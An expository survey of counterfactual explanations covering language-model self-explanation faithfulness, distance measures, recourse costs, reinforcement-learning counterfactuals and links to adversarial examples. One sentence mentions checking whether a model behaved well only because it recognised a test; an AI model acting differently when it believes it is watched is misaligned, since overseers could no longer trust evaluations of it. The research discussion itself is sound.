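*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a related test of 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model classified a case and explained its answer in words. Other models then predicted how the first model would classify a similar real case, with and without seeing the explanation. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. Larger Qwen 3 models gave more helpful explanations, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

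Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. This experiment tested written reasons rather than edits. Nobody appears to have repeated the complete-table test on the frontier models of 2026.

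### Prompts that make the edits look better

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a rationale-guided prompt, asking the model to list the words that caused its label and then change only those. They compared the edits with passages people had marked as evidence for the correct label. In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this prompt gave the highest share of changes inside those passages. It also kept the edited text closest to the original in 15 combinations.

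The rationale-guided prompt produced edits that looked more human, but they were less faithful than those from a prompt that kept the model's first answer in the conversation while it wrote the edit. Its flip rate averaged 63%, compared with 65% for that prompt, and was lower in 13 of the 20 combinations. It did slightly better than the plain prompt, which averaged 62%, and had the higher flip rate in 11 combinations. The loss is clearest in the three largest Qwen models, where the rationale-guided prompt had the lowest flip rate of the three on both tasks.

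If the model lists the words a person would pick instead of the ones its label depends on, its edit can look sensible and still fail, as "A tedious romantic film" did with the toy review classifier. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that a similar prompt lowered Llama 3.3 70B's validity from 90% to 47% on decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, but raised it from 87% to 91% on sentence pairs.

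### Training models to predict themselves

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting their own behaviour because ordinary training never rewards them for doing it well. Several groups have since trained models specifically to explain or predict their own behaviour.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained models on counterfactual edits. They blanked out each word of a text in turn to find the one that mattered most to the model's label, much as SEDC does in its first round. They then replaced that word with one that suited another label and used the result as a training example. After training, the share of one-word edits that changed a 13-billion-parameter model's label rose from 30% to 60% for tweet sentiment and from 5% to 42% for news topics, but fell from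 24% to 19% for sentence pairs. Training on one task helped little with counterfactual edits on another.

Karvonen and colleagues gave models the easier task of predicting whether a proposed edit would change their behaviour. They trained two Qwen models on results from CHIVE, and both improved substantially at this task, even on prompts from a different source and on questions with a planted hint. On unseen investigations, the trained models were nearly as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the same conversations but no such training.

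A model that can predict what influences its answer won't necessarily mention it in an explanation. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words or hints into questions and trained two models with 8 billion parameters to predict whether the insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between the predictions and the actual effects rose from near zero to between 0.54 and 0.66, but the models' explanations still left out insertions that had changed the answer. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for mentioning an insertion only if it had changed the answer produced similar correlations for the explanations. The skill carried over to new datasets but barely between inserted words and hints. *Self-CTRL* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding agreement between a model's description of its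 behaviour in one context and its actual behaviour in another.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model can explain itself better than an outsider can. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on data about themselves and about each other, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by contrast, a model's own explanations removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the prediction errors than other models' explanations of the same answer. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a different kind of advantage. As training changed a model's behaviour, its self-explanations matched the new behaviour better than they matched the fixed examples it was learning from.

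Even if real, an advantage of this size would matter little for counterfactual edits, because anyone who can query the model can test the edit. Self-knowledge would be more useful where no clean edit exists, for example when checking whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

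## What should count as a small change?

Mayne and colleagues had to choose a distance function before they could say that a language model's edit was too large. Any claim that a counterfactual is the nearest one also depends on the distance function, whether an optimiser, a search or a person produced the counterfactual. The model being explained determines only which changed inputs are valid.

### Counting changes, adding them up or squaring them

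Write xₖ for the original value of feature k and x'ₖ for its value in the counterfactual. Four simple distances are in common use:

- L0 is the number of features for which x'ₖ differs from xₖ.
- L1 is the sum of the changes, Σ |x'ₖ − xₖ|.
- L2, or Euclidean distance, is √Σ (x'ₖ − xₖ)².
- L∞ is the largest single change, max |x'ₖ − xₖ|.

Researchers often use L0 to measure sparsity and one of the others to measure proximity. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for example, pairs L0 with L1.

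The toy applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 2, and needs one more point. Under L0, raising her income to 40 and clearing her debt are equally good, since each changes one feature. Raising her income to a million is just as good, because L0 ignores the size of a change. Under L1, clearing the debt is best, with a distance of 2 compared with 10 for raising her income to 40. Under L2, the best answer is an income of 30.4 and a debt of 0.08.

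Under L1, every unit of change to a feature adds the same amount to the distance, so the smallest total change puts everything into the feature that raises the score fastest. L1 therefore tends to give sparse answers. Under L2, the first small change to any feature adds almost nothing to the squared distance, so L2 tends to spread the change over many features. For example, raising the applicant's income by 0.38 adds 0.15 to the squared distance, but it lets her reduce her debt by 0.08 less, which subtracts 0.30.

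L∞ spreads the change even more. It gives an income of 31.7 and a debt of 0.33, because once one feature has moved by 1.67, moving the other by the same amount does not increase the distance. This may partly explain why Karimi and colleagues' exact solver changed people's ages so often under this distance.

Wachter and colleagues give a second argument for L1, for cases where people use a counterfactual to look for mistakes in their records. If errors in different fields are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common than under a bell curve, the correction with the smallest L1 distance is the most probable one.

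### Putting features on one scale

L1, L2 and L∞ all treat a change of a thousand in income as equal to a change of a thousand in debt. Suppose the lender recorded debt in pounds and income in thousands. Clearing the debt would then be a change of 2,000 and raising income would still be a change of 10, so the recommendation under L1 would be an income of 40, even though the applicant and the lending rule were the same.

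The usual remedy is to divide each change by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data. With sₖ for the spread of feature k, the scaled distances are:

scaled L1 = Σ |x'ₖ − xₖ| / sₖ

scaled L2 = √Σ ((x'ₖ − xₖ) / sₖ)²

Suppose the standard deviation is 15 for income and 2 for debt. Clearing the debt is then a change of one standard deviation, while raising income by 10 is a change of two thirds of one. Minimising scaled L1 therefore gives an income of 40 with the debt unchanged, the opposite of the raw L1 result. Minimising scaled L2 gives an income of 36.9 and a debt of 1.38.

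A few extreme cases can inflate a standard deviation. The incomes 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 have a standard deviation of about 7, but if the last person earns 500 instead, it jumps to 189. The median absolute deviation is much more stable:

MADₖ = median of |xₖ − median(xₖ)| over all cases in the data

Both sets of incomes have a median of 30, and the median distance from 30 is 5 in each. The median absolute deviation is zero when more than half of the cases share one value, as with capital gains in census data, which are zero for about 90% of people. The formula would then divide by zero, so someone has to choose a substitute for the deviation.

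### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues encountered the problem of scale in their first experiment, with the network that predicts law students' grades. Its inputs were race, an entrance exam score and earlier grade-point average (GPA). They asked what would have to differ for the predicted grade to be exactly average. The first version of their paper began with unscaled L2. The table shows the four students from that version, with exam score, GPA and race in that order.

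| Original | Unscaled L2 | Unscaled L2, race restricted to 0 or 1 | L2 scaled by standard deviation, race restricted to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5, 3.3, 0 | 30.7, 3.7, −0.65 | 31.2, 4.4, 0 | 33.0, 3.3, 0 |
| 36, 3.9, 0 | 39.2, 2.6, 2.02 | 38.2, 1.2, 0 | 32.3, 3.8, 0 |
| 36, 2.6, 0 | 35.8, 2.3, 0.49 | 35.4, 1.8, 0 | 34.1, 2.6, 0 |
| 36, 2.7, 0 | 35.8, 2.4, 0.53 | 35.4, 1.8, 0 | 34.0, 2.7, 0 |

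Restricting race to its two permitted values removed the meaningless race values in the second column but required even larger changes in grades. The first student would have needed a GPA of 4.4, above the usual maximum of 4.0, and the second student's GPA would have had to fall from 3.9 to 1.2.

This happened because of the units. GPA varies over a few points and exam scores over tens of points, so a one-point difference between students means much more in GPA than in exam scores, but unscaled L2 gives both the same weight. When Wachter and colleagues divided each feature's change by that feature's standard deviation, nearly all the change was in the exam score. GPA stayed the same for three students and changed by 0.1 for the other. Race stayed at 0 even when the optimiser was allowed to change it.

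The optimiser had not made a mistake in the unscaled runs. In raw units, the first student's unscaled answer is 1.3 away from the original (with race held at 0), while the scaled answer is 2.5 away. The scaled answer is nearer only when distance is measured in scaled units.

A later version of the paper adds another distance measure, L1 divided by the median absolute deviation. In its results for five students, none of the counterfactuals changed GPA. When race was free to vary, the optimiser still returned values such as 0.1 and 0.2. When race was restricted to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for the two students coded 1 changed it. In one of these, the predicted grade would be average if the student had an exam score of 33.5 and were "white". All four students in the first version's table were coded 0, so its readers would not have seen the model's dependence on race.

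Wachter and colleagues used the same scaled L1 distance on a network that predicts diabetes from eight variables. For two of the three patients they describe, the counterfactual changed only the insulin level, and for the third it changed insulin and glucose.

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that most of the literature soon adopted L1 distance scaled by the median absolute deviation. If that consensus ever held, it has since loosened. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that implementations usually default to generic measures such as Euclidean or Gower distance.

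### Categories and correlated features

Gower distance suits data that mix numbers with categories. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) define it in *counterfactuals*, a paper about software for the R programming language, as an average over all n features:

Gower = (1/n) Σ δₖ

For a numerical feature, δₖ is the change divided by the feature's range in the data. For a categorical feature, it is 1 if the value differs and 0 if it doesn't. Mayne and colleagues used this distance in their tests of language models, replacing ordered categories, such as levels of education, with ranks.

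With ranges of 100 for income and 10 for debt, changing the toy applicant's income to 40 is a smaller change than clearing the debt, with a distance of 0.05 against 0.10. But a range depends only on the highest and lowest values in the data. If a single person owed 50, the distance for clearing the debt would drop to 0.02, and that would become the nearest counterfactual.

Gower distance also treats any change of category as large. If the lender recorded occupation too, a change of job would count as much as an income rising from 0 to 100. *ElliCE* (2026) addresses this by giving each category a weight. It adds the weights of the changed categories to the squared numerical changes and takes the square root. Google's What-If Tool derives its weights from the data. According to Dandl and colleagues, it counts a difference in category as the probability that two random cases share a value for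 that feature. If 90% of applicants are employees and 10% are self-employed, a difference counts as 0.82, but if applicants are spread evenly over 20 occupations, it counts as only 0.05.

None of these distances takes account of how features vary together. Mahalanobis distance does, by using the covariance matrix Σ, a table of the features' variances and of how each pair of features varies jointly:

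Mahalanobis = √((x' − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x' − x))

If the features are uncorrelated, Mahalanobis distance is the same as L2 scaled by standard deviation. If they are correlated, a change that follows the pattern in the data counts as smaller than one that goes against it. Suppose that applicants who earn more also tend to owe more, with a correlation of 0.8. The nearest counterfactual then has an income of £42,400 and a debt of £2,470, so the applicant would have to earn £12,400 more and borrow another £470. The extra debt lowers her score, so she needs more income to make up for it. The distance is still smaller than if she raised her income alone, because a high income with a low debt is unusual in this dataset.

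| Distance | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Raw L1 | 30 | 0 |
| Raw L2 | 30.4 | 0.08 |
| Raw L∞ | 31.7 | 0.33 |
| L1 scaled by standard deviation | 40 | 2 |
| L2 scaled by standard deviation | 36.9 | 1.38 |
| Gower, with ranges of 100 and 10 | 40 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis, with a correlation of 0.8 | 42.4 | 2.47 |

Every row lies on the decision boundary and is the nearest counterfactual by its own distance measure. The advice to the applicant would range from "pay off your debt" to "borrow a little more", depending on a choice of measure that she will probably never see.

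### Texts and images

A text has no fixed list of features whose values can be subtracted, so researchers measure a change by counting edits or comparing meanings. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. If each edit changes one word, "A gripping romantic film" is at distance 1 from both "A tedious romantic film" and "A gripping horror film".

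Edit distance is easy to check by hand, but it ignores meaning. Inserting "not" into a sentence is one edit and can reverse what it says, while a faithful paraphrase may replace every word. An embedding distance is meant to solve this. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, e(t), called its embedding, and the distance is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

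embedding distance = 1 − e(t) · e(t') / (‖e(t)‖ ‖e(t')‖)

When distance is measured between embeddings, paraphrases are close together. But the distance depends on what the embedding model has learned. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar embeddings, and "good" and "bad" occur in very similar contexts, so a review and its opposite can also be close. Readers cannot verify the distance by looking at the two texts.

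When the features are an image's pixels, the choice between L1 and L2 has visible effects. In an image of 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, darkening every pixel by 0.01 gives an L1 distance of 100, and so does repainting 100 pixels from white to black. The L2 distance is 1 for the darkening and 10 for the repainting. L2 therefore favours faint changes all over the image, which people can barely see. Wachter and colleagues complained that research on adversarial examples also tended to favour small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation needs large changes to a few.

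*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between which pixels differ and how much they differ, and notes that the right balance may depend on the domain. It therefore evaluates its images with L1, L2 and two measures closer to human vision, SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and LPIPS compares how a trained neural network responds to the two images. A counterfactual succeeds only if it flips the prediction and is within a set distance of the original, so the same image may succeed under one measure and fail under another.

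### Does distance measure effort?

A standard deviation describes how much people differ from each other. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that data about those differences can't show how hard it would be for a loan applicant to change, which is what she needs to know. One lender's data might make an extra $5,000 of income equivalent to an extra year in the same job, while a competitor's data might put the figure at $10,000, and nothing outside the data shows which is right.

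Suppose a competitor of the toy lender uses the same formula, but its customers' debts have a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2. By scaled L1, clearing the applicant's debt is now a change of 0.5 and raising her income a change of 0.67. The competitor therefore tells her to clear her debt, while the first lender tells her to earn more, and the advice differs only because other people's debts do.

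Barocas and colleagues also point out that a person's action rarely changes just one feature. Suppose a lender scores income and length of employment. An applicant who is told to earn more might find a better-paid job, but this would reset her length of employment and could leave her still short of approval. If she waited for a raise instead, both features would go up, so she would need a smaller raise than the explanation stated. Time also matters. If she could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job for another six months, and the raise would take six months of hard work, she might as well wait.

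Lenders find it even harder to account for how a change would affect the rest of a person's life. Someone about to move to a job with better health insurance is unlikely to stay put because a credit model gives a higher score for long employment. A higher income has many benefits besides the loan, so an applicant may sensibly prefer it even when the method counts another change as smaller. The same change may also require little sacrifice from one person and a great deal from another.

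These objections apply to counterfactuals used as advice. They matter less to someone who wants to understand or contest a decision, since an error in her record involves no effort on her part. Barocas and colleagues warn that a distance that measured effort could mislead such a person, because directing attention to whatever is easiest to change could hide that the decision depended largely on something like race.

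### Asking people what a change would cost

One answer is to ask the person concerned how difficult they would find each change. Interfaces such as GAM Coach let users react to plans the software has already produced. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) proposes asking beforehand, by letting users rule out some changes and then rank the remaining features by preference or score them. It cites psychological and qualitative research suggesting that ranking takes little effort and improves satisfaction and trust. It also proposes combining the two approaches, so that users rank features first and correct the plans later.

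Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, avoid asking for numbers at all. People see two complete plans and say which would be easier to carry out. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such choices into scores, then infers a cost for each feature. In its usual form, it relates the costs of plans A and B to people's choices like this:

probability of calling A easier = 1 / (1 + e^(cost of A − cost of B))

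If earning £10,000 more has a difficulty score of 1 and clearing the debt has a score of 2, people should call the first plan easier about 73% of the time. Rawal and Lakkaraju work backwards from people's actual choices to find the scores that best fit them. Their survey doesn't have to include every pair of features, because comparisons that share a feature can be linked through it.

*Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) presents a method that learns a cost matrix for one person by asking them questions, and uses it in place of Σ⁻¹ in the Mahalanobis formula. Many matrices still fit the answers after a limited number of questions, so the method looks for a recommendation that takes all of them into account instead of relying on a single estimate.

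Elicited costs address the complaint that people differ, but they can't capture what someone fails to think of, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can state every constraint that matters. They also warn that asking for more would intrude on an applicant's privacy, since a lender would have to know about her health, her family and her plans to give advice that fits her life. A short ranking of features seems a reasonable compromise because it reveals little about her but is enough to rule out the worst advice.

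### Deriving the distance from the data

Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, take the opposite approach and rely more on the data. They start by observing that, for a linear model with squared error and squared L2 distance, minimising Wachter's objective is the same as finding the most probable point under a bell-shaped distribution that treats counterfactuals as scattered around the original input. This distribution does not depend on where real cases lie, so nothing in it keeps the answer near real people.

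Williams and colleagues instead treat the original input and the counterfactual as two correlated draws from the same population. From this they derive a distance that replaces the original input with a point m:

squared distance = (x' − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x' − m), where m = αx + (1 − α)μ

Here μ is the average of the data and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α close to 1, this is nearly the Mahalanobis distance from the original input. Lower values of α move the centre towards μ.

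Suppose the average applicant at the toy lender has an income of 45 and a debt of 2, with the same standard deviations as before and no correlation. With α = 0.5, the centre is an income of 37.5 and a debt of 2, and the nearest approved input has an income of 39.2 and a debt of 1.85. If α is below 1/3, the lender would approve the centre itself, and the answer then depends more on the average applicant than on the one who asked. The choice of α therefore matters as much as the choice of distance.

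Williams and colleagues used their distance in four existing methods (Wachter's, DiCE, Growing Spheres and FACE), ran each on four datasets, and measured what share of a counterfactual's five nearest real neighbours had the wanted label. The share rose in all 16 comparisons but sometimes stayed low, as with Wachter's method on census data, where it rose from 6% to 12%. L2 distance from the original input also rose in 15 of the 16, as expected, because the methods no longer minimised it.

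The new distance had a worse side effect on one credit dataset, where Wachter's counterfactuals contained an average of 6.9 changes that were unnecessary for the prediction, up from 1.8. Features in that dataset are strongly correlated, and the direction in which applicants vary most is only weakly related to the model's decision. Staying close to the pattern in the data therefore meant changing many features unnecessarily.

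They also surveyed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, showing them counterfactuals from two methods at a time and asking which was more "satisfying". The methods were DiCE, which stays close to the original input, FACE, which returns real cases, and their own, which falls between the two. They collected 430 comparisons on German credit data, 573 on census data and 481 on synthetic data about lung cancer, and found no universal favourite. Only one of the nine pairings showed a statistically significant preference, which was for DiCE over FACE on the lung-cancer data.

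Williams and colleagues noticed some preference for larger changes, contrary to the usual assumption. On the credit data, respondents praised an explanation for its detail in 28 of their written justifications and for having fewer changes in only two. On the census data, the figures were at least 40 and eight. One respondent rejected a counterfactual because it had "too few changes" to lift someone's income above $50,000.

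That is weak evidence against minimal changes. The 28 justifications account for under 7% of the choices on the credit data, and some respondents seem to have judged the profiles as descriptions of a person, where more information looks better. None of them had to make the changes. Other respondents picked an explanation because of one feature they would hate to change, which fits the view that people consider personal difficulties that no dataset records.

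### Distance as steps in an environment

For some systems, we can measure the effort a change takes by counting the steps needed to make it. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, to choose actions that earn reward. The agent's input is the current state of the game, so a counterfactual is a changed state in which the agent would choose a different action.

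*Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) measures the size of a change using the agent's own network. The network compresses each screen into 256 numbers before it picks an action, and a second network maps these numbers to a latent space in which small moves should correspond to realistic screens. Gradient descent finds a nearby point in this space that makes the desired action more probable. A generator then draws the new screen from the action probabilities at that point and an encoding of the old screen, which is trained to exclude information about the agent's action.

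Thirty people who weren't machine-learning experts rated the realism of screens from the game Space Invaders on a six-point scale. Real screens averaged 4.97, the counterfactuals 4.00 and those from a stripped-down generator 1.93. The difference between real and counterfactual screens was not statistically significant, but the gap was almost a full point and the sample was small, so the result hardly shows that they look equally real. After seeing ten counterfactuals, 15 participants rated their understanding of the agent higher than before, eight rated it lower and seven rated it the same. That result wasn't significant either (p = 0.098), and people's ratings of their own understanding are weak evidence that they understand the agent.

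A follow-up paper, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021), reports a study in which participants had a task with a correct answer. They had to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one trained without being able to see its own ship. After watching videos of both, 57% of a group of 30 chose correctly. After seeing the counterfactuals, 90% did, and 60% could name the flaw, which none of them had done before.

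Another group of 30 saw real screens instead. Each was chosen from 25 million screens as the closest to the original, in the agent's latent space, for which the agent took a different action. The group's success rate fell from 63% to 47%. Many of the chosen screens looked very different from the original, with rows of aliens added or removed, so closeness in the latent space was a poor guide to what people would see as a small change.

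The generated screens can be impossible, though. In one from the game Seaquest, the player had two submarines. Even a realistic screen may be out of the agent's reach. If a counterfactual moves the agent to the other side of a long wall, the two screens are almost identical, but the agent might need a dozen moves to get around the wall.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search over sequences of actions. Their method builds a tree with the current state at the root and a branch for every action the agent could take, then extends the most promising branches. It scores each sequence on three things:

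- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence.
- Fidelity is based on how likely the agent itself would be to take those actions. If an agent nearly always picks up the blue key, a counterfactual that begins with the red key says little about it.
- Stochastic certainty is based on how often the sequence leads to the wanted action when the search replays it, since the environment may change at random along the way.

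The best-scoring sequence that ends in a state where the agent chooses the wanted action gives the counterfactual, together with directions for getting there.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which generates images directly, in two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent has to shoot a dragon while trees and walls grow back in its way. All the counterfactuals RACCER found there were valid and possible under the rules, whereas 58% of GANterfactual-RL's were valid and 76% were possible. RACCER found a counterfactual in only 75% of cases, but in about two thirds of its failures, a well-trained agent would never take the desired action.

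In a study of 121 people, those who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals predicted the agent's next action correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had seen GANterfactual-RL's. The difference was significant but small. RACCER gave no advantage when participants had to pick which of two agents suited a given aim. They were correct 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL.

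RACCER needs no access to the agent's network, but as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, it needs access to the environment's dynamics. This access is easy to arrange in a game, but usually impossible when the environment is an applicant's career. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) finds that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals for reinforcement learning only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

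A simulator of diabetes patients comes somewhat closer to practice. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, used one to ask which insulin doses would have controlled a patient's blood sugar better. Here the starting state stays fixed and the actions change, so the distance compares the original doses aᵢ with the alternative doses a'ᵢ:

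distance = Σ |aᵢ − a'ᵢ| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

In their example, an alternative hour of treatment at a distance of 1.13 from the original raised the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7. Dividing by the original dose makes a change from 1 unit to 2 count about as much as one from 10 to 20. The small constant δ prevents division by zero, but it also affects how much the distance grows when insulin is added at a moment when the patient originally got none. The smaller δ is, the more the formula penalises adding a dose, regardless of how a doctor would judge the change.

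## When is a counterfactual realistic?

A small distance from the original input doesn't show whether anyone like the counterfactual exists, or could. People who ask for a realistic counterfactual may have any of four things in mind, which are easiest to tell apart if the toy lender also records age and education:

- Every value lies within its possible range. A debt of minus £100 fails this test.
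- The combination of values occurs in the data. An age of 19 is possible and so is a doctorate, but the lender probably has no customer with both.
- The person can reach the new state, given what causes what. The lender has plenty of customers ten years younger than the applicant, but she can't become one of them.
- People find the case believable. An edited 5 fails if the network reads it as a 3 and everyone else still sees a 5.

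Limiting the range of each feature is enough for the first. The second is what researchers usually mean by plausibility, and most remedies target it because they can estimate it from training data. The third requires knowledge of how the world works, or a simulator like those for game-playing agents. The fourth depends on who is judging. The people who drew complete rotors for Delaney and colleagues seem to have had a typical helicopter in mind. A genuine record of a low earner with millions in savings may look like a mistake.

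### When the nearest counterfactual is an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed very slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. A search for the nearest counterfactual can accidentally produce one, because many tiny changes can together alter the model's output.

Suppose a linear classifier gives each pixel in a 10,000-pixel image a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the score has to rise by 5 to change the class. Shifting every pixel by 0.005 in the favourable direction does this, and nobody would see the difference. A visible stroke would have to change at least 50 pixels by the full brightness range to have the same effect. The invisible change is much nearer to the original by Euclidean distance, at 0.5 against 7.1. A model with only two features, such as income and debt, has too few for tiny changes to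 add up in this way.

Neural networks can also assign a high probability to a counterfactual that doesn't look like its target class. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used Wachter's method to alter an image of a handwritten 9 so that a network with over 90% accuracy would classify it as a 7. The altered image was almost indistinguishable from the original, yet the network gave it a very high probability of being a 7.

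Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples and counterfactuals differ mathematically or only in purpose. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that the two are formally equivalent but differ in what the changes mean. "Earn £10,000 more" explains something to an applicant because she knows what income is, whereas "brighten pixel 3,481" means nothing to her. They conclude that explaining deep networks satisfactorily will require ways to interpret their hidden layers. Altmeyer, in an early draft of the 2023 paper *ECCCos from the Black Box*, attributes the difference to intent, since an attacker wants the change to go unnoticed.

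*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* argues that the two differ in two formal properties, their relation to the true label and their tolerance for distance. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, but a counterfactual doesn't. An edited 9 that the model now classifies as a 7 is both if it still shows a 9, but only a counterfactual if someone has redrawn it as a proper 7. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, instead use the size of the change, and treat a changed input as adversarial as long as no feature has moved by more than a set amount. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derive upper bounds on how far apart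 their answers can be.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The definition of the nearest counterfactual includes the model, the wanted output and the distance, but not the true label or what a person would notice, so an algorithm that solves it has no way to avoid adversarial examples. The true label formally distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples, but someone has to supply it. The remedies for unrealistic counterfactuals all add information, usually from the training data.

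### Staying connected to real cases

A classifier must classify every input, including those in regions where it has seen no data. A random forest may have a small pocket of approvals inside a region of refusals, although no approved customer was ever in that pocket. A counterfactual from that pocket is valid, but it reflects an accident of training. *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a physician whose diagnostic tool offers an explanation that no existing medical case supports.

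They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model classifies correctly, and the model's output stays the same all the way along. A computer can't check every point on a path, so in practice they look for a chain of points, each less than a small distance ε from the next, that all get the same output. Their test for whether a case is at risk works like this:

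1. Find the nearest correctly classified training case with the other output, and draw a ball around the original input that just reaches it.
2. Sample many points in the ball, keep those with the other output, and group together points that are less than ε apart.
3. Count a group as justified if it contains a real case. For the remaining groups, sample further and further out until they connect to a real case or stop growing.

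Across five combinations of data and classifier, between 29% and 81% of test cases had some unjustified counterfactuals nearby. The highest figure came from a random forest that predicts reoffending.

The figures show that such pockets exist but don't measure how often searches end up in them. To measure that, Laugel and colleagues ran three existing methods on the cases in which more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. Growing Spheres, their own earlier method, returned a justified counterfactual 94% of the time on the reoffending data and 84% or 93% of the time on house prices, depending on the classifier. It did worse on two small datasets, with 63% and 67%. Because the test used only the most dangerous cases, the overall failure rate on the two real-world problems was probably low.

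Justification is also a weak requirement. The toy lender approves everyone on one side of a straight line, so a path within the approval region connects any approved input to any approved customer. Even an input with an income of a million or a negative debt is therefore justified. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression, also linear, can't produce an unjustified counterfactual. They also mention ongoing experiments in which adversarial examples seemed to be justified. If those results hold, justification rules out artefacts in empty regions but not imperceptible changes.

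*FACE* (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations; Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) requires a path between the original input and the counterfactual. The paper gives the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double their salary. Some people earn that salary, but the applicant may have to acquire skills first. FACE therefore looks for a counterfactual that lies among many real cases and that the applicant can reach through other well-populated regions of the data, even if another counterfactual is closer to the original input.

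The method works on a network of past cases:

1. Connect every pair of cases that are close enough together, leaving out steps that break a rule, such as a change of sex or a fall in age.
2. Give each connection a cost that grows with its length and with the scarcity of data around it.
3. List the cases that the model assigns to the wanted class with enough confidence and that lie in a dense enough region.
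4. Use Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find the shortest route through a network, to find the cheapest path from the original input to one of them.

With p for the estimated density of the data, the cost of a step from case i to case j is:

cost = −log p((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

A single step of length 10 across a gap where the density is 0.001 has a weight of 6.9 × 10 = 69. A detour of total length 14 through regions with a density of 0.1 has a weight of 2.3 × 14 = 32, so FACE takes the detour. The formula uses the density only at the midpoint of each step, so FACE can miss a narrow gap elsewhere on the step, though limiting the length of each step reduces the risk. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) gives the exact version, which integrates −log p along the whole line.

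The network is easy to personalise. If an applicant doesn't want to change jobs, the lender can delete the connections that involve a new job and run the search again. But if the lender changes the rule for costs, it has to rebuild the network.

The evidence for FACE in the original paper consists of illustrations. On artificial data, FACE found no counterfactual with the strictest thresholds, a good one with looser thresholds and a bad one with still looser thresholds, so the result depends heavily on choosing them well. On handwritten digits, the path from a 0 to an 8 passed through a series of gradually changing zeros.

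A dense path also doesn't prove that a person could follow it. Each point on it is a different person, and the data usually don't record whether anyone has moved from one point to the next. For example, a path from a 50-year-old to a 30-year-old may pass through many customers in their forties. FACE excludes that path only because someone has specified that age can't fall, and Poyiadzi and colleagues call this kind of knowledge essential.

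### Searching a compressed version of the data

FACE can only return cases that already exist, whereas a generative model can produce new ones that resemble them. Several methods use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each case into a point in the latent space, and its decoder turns points back into full cases. After training on real cases, the decoder should turn most points into something realistic, so a search through the latent space should stay among realistic cases.

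Revise applies Wachter's idea there. With G for the decoder and z for a point in the latent space, it solves this problem:

minimise, over z, ℓ(f(G(z)), y') + λ d(x, G(z))

*Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) presents Revise, a method that starts from the original input's latent code, z, and changes it in gradient steps. After each step, the decoder turns z into a full record, and the search stops when the classifier gives that record the wanted output. The gradient has to pass through both the decoder and the classifier, so Revise needs both to be differentiable.

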